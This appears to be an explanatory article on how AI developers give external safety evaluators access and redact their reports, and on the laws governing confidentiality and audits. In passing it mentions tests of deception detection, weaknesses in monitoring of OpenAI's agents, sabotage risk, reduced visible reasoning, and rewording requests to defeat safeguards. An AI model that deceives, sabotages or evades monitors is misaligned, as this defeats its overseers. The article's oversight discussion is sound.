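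One of Reuters' sources said that, besides the bar on working at two developers at once, the two sides were discussing having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work to keep them from carrying secrets to rivals.

An observer might stop someone from photographing a screen, but an employee who thinks a safety test is badly designed may not want to tell an evaluator that in front of a colleague.

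The bar on simultaneous work would be expensive. If every team had six people, like METR's at Anthropic, covering four developers at once would take 24 people, none of whom could split their week between two companies. The bar would have to apply to individuals rather than whole organisations, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two METR teams could still talk to each other, so METR would need an information barrier, meaning rules and separate systems that keep one team's information from the other.

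The companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of their discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract already in use that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

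Evaluators have little bargaining power because developers choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that insists on better terms may get no access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work, and President Trump has called it only "morally binding". In a public letter, more than 200 researchers asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

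### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilots

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators. According to Reuters, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's promise that it cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance.

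A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research is to send six people for four months and publish two reports. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, in which the nonprofit will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

| Arrangement | Access | Contact with staff | Grounds for redaction | Developer's approval | Right to explain redactions |
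|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | A narrow investigation | More limited than METR's | Approval covers the whole text | Required | Only in text that Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than in the lowest tier | More limited than METR's | Similar to METR's | Not required | Yes; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Employee-like, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Staff may share information as with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Narrow categories defined in advance | Not required | Yes, without revealing the content |
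| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed claims, models and periods | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Not required for the report, but OpenAI must confirm some information from staff | Yes, including the effect on Apollo's conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Researchers who can provide context | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not required, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Yes, if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

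OpenAI's terms with Transluce protect OpenAI's secrets better than Anthropic's terms with METR protect Anthropic's, but they leave more to the company's discretion. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public will not see those results. The OpenAI Foundation Board's Safety and Security Committee will get an unredacted version of the findings, so someone outside the company's management can act on them. Transluce can also appeal to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

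The terms quoted by thezvi also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can publish an employee's claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and accidentally disclosed secrets out of the report. It may also discourage employees from speaking, because a request for confirmation could reveal to OpenAI who had talked.

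Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides whom to authorise, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Access to Slack would show evaluators what employees say when no evaluator is present, but a search for one safety problem could also turn up launch dates, model designs and customers' names.

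The other two pilots have different limits. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though according to ITPro it will also publish its findings.

These terms are still better for evaluators than OpenAI's earlier ones. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a test in July and August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

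Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture may prove the most important limit on METR. Architecture is an obvious trade secret, but it can also affect safety. If a developer adopted a design that made its model write down less of its reasoning, as The Information reported of OpenAI's Astra, an evaluator without access to the architecture might notice the change without knowing what caused it.

### The dispute over METR's redacted report

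On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff had spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. The material included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative,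 according to the German translation of METR's redaction summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

METR used this right to publish a table of key evidence showing what it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. In the invented case, a note that the developer had removed "a passage on how rewording a request defeats the safeguards" would give an attacker half of the repair-job trick.

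The missing evidence matters because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Suppose the rate of progress has doubled. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.45 times its old rate if AI accounts for 55% of the increase, but at only 1.05 times if AI accounts for 95%. Both percentages fit "most of the acceleration", but they imply very different things about how fast progress could become as AI improves. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

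METR could still issue a warning without revealing everything it was based on. After reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it said the public version understated the acceleration.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason concerns safety, because the dangers METR had described would grow if rivals copied whatever was speeding up Anthropic's research. That argument is plausible, but both reasons apply to the same passages, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have published them if only one had applied. McCandlish accepted that the redactions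 make METR's work harder to check.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for the public to rely on experts' private judgement. Financial auditors can give a short opinion because accountants largely agree on the rules behind it, but AI evaluators have no such rules. Other researchers also cannot improve an evaluator's methods if they cannot see how it reached its conclusions. This is a strong argument for publishing evidence, but a weaker one for publishing the technical details that would help a rival copy a training method.

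Redaction limits only what the published report passes on, since METR's researchers still know what Anthropic removed.

One compromise is to let another trusted party read the full version. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and told the public, among other things, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for the redactions. In November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, sought a similar role for the committee by asking Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on acceleration. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, on the grounds that the missing information could accelerate other developers.

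Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason to withhold something from the public is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it secret. This answers the roadmap argument only if the committee does keep the report secret. The Australian Senate committee that investigated PwC published the firm's emails, and parliamentary privilege would make it very hard for Anthropic to sue British MPs who published the report. Letting one or two of the committee's advisers read the report at Anthropic's office would be less risky than sending a copy.

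A right to criticise redactions is useful only if evaluators are willing to use it. METR admits that its need for good relationships with developers affected its risk report on four of them, including by making it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR and Redwood likewise said in their report on the Hugging Face attack that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Disclosing these pressures helps, but an evaluator's silence about a redaction is still weak evidence that the redaction was justified.

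### Legal duties on people who hold results

Trade-secret law can bind people who never signed a contract. In the United States, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Developers insist on confidentiality clauses partly because a company that gives results to outsiders without any promise of secrecy may lose this protection.

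Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner of a trade secret can sue someone who reveals it in breach of a duty to keep it secret, unless the disclosure is protected whistleblowing. The owner can also sue a recipient who uses the secret and knew, or should have known, about the breach. A rival that bought an unreleased test score from a developer's penetration tester could therefore be liable even if it had no confidentiality agreement with the developer. A court can order the rival to stop using the score and pay damages, but the developer has to discover the leak first.

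The law does not cover every result. Someone who discovers the repair-job trick on their own by trying the released model has not stolen it. A government institute's unpublished test questions might not count as a trade secret either, because the institute does not compete with anyone. Companies' secrets have more protection when the government holds them, because US federal employees commit a crime if they reveal, without legal authority, trade secrets they learned through their work. This would apply to staff at the American testing centre.

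Since August 2025, Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act has required the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data strictly necessary to assess a risk, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The article has exceptions, such as for criminal proceedings, and sets no fine of its own for a leak.

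Article 78 of the EU AI Act would bind an expert whom the Commission appointed to test a model. It is less clear that the article binds an evaluator working for a developer under a private agreement, as Apollo does for OpenAI. That evaluator's duties come mainly from its contract and from trade-secret law.

### Legal duties on developers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement. The office can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge the developer's compliance with the act, or to investigate risks that could affect society widely. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. The power took effect in August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer does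 not choose the testers in such an evaluation or negotiate their publication rights.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. They must give the AI Office unredacted reports on these models, except where national security law requires redactions, but can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. They must also pass on external evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality agreements permit, while the evaluators keep control over publication. The AI Office can therefore read material that is withheld from the public, which is similar to the access Byrne wants for his committee.

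California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far third-party evaluators took part. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR negotiated a similar right to explain redactions, but under SB 53 the developer writes the explanation.

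SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A leaked test result is not such an incident by itself, and the theft of a model's weights is one only if it leads to death or injury. The act would not have required anyone to report METR's exposed transcripts, so a developer that wants to be told about such an exposure needs a breach-notice clause in its contract.

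Two other state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers in Illinois will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by refusing an auditor's terms altogether, but the audits will also give one more outside party access to each company's sensitive information.

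Amodei proposed going further in the week of Anthropic's letter to Byrne, when he published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The proposal has no legal force. If a legislature adopted the speed limit, regulators would have to measure how fast each developer was moving, and they would probably need the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.
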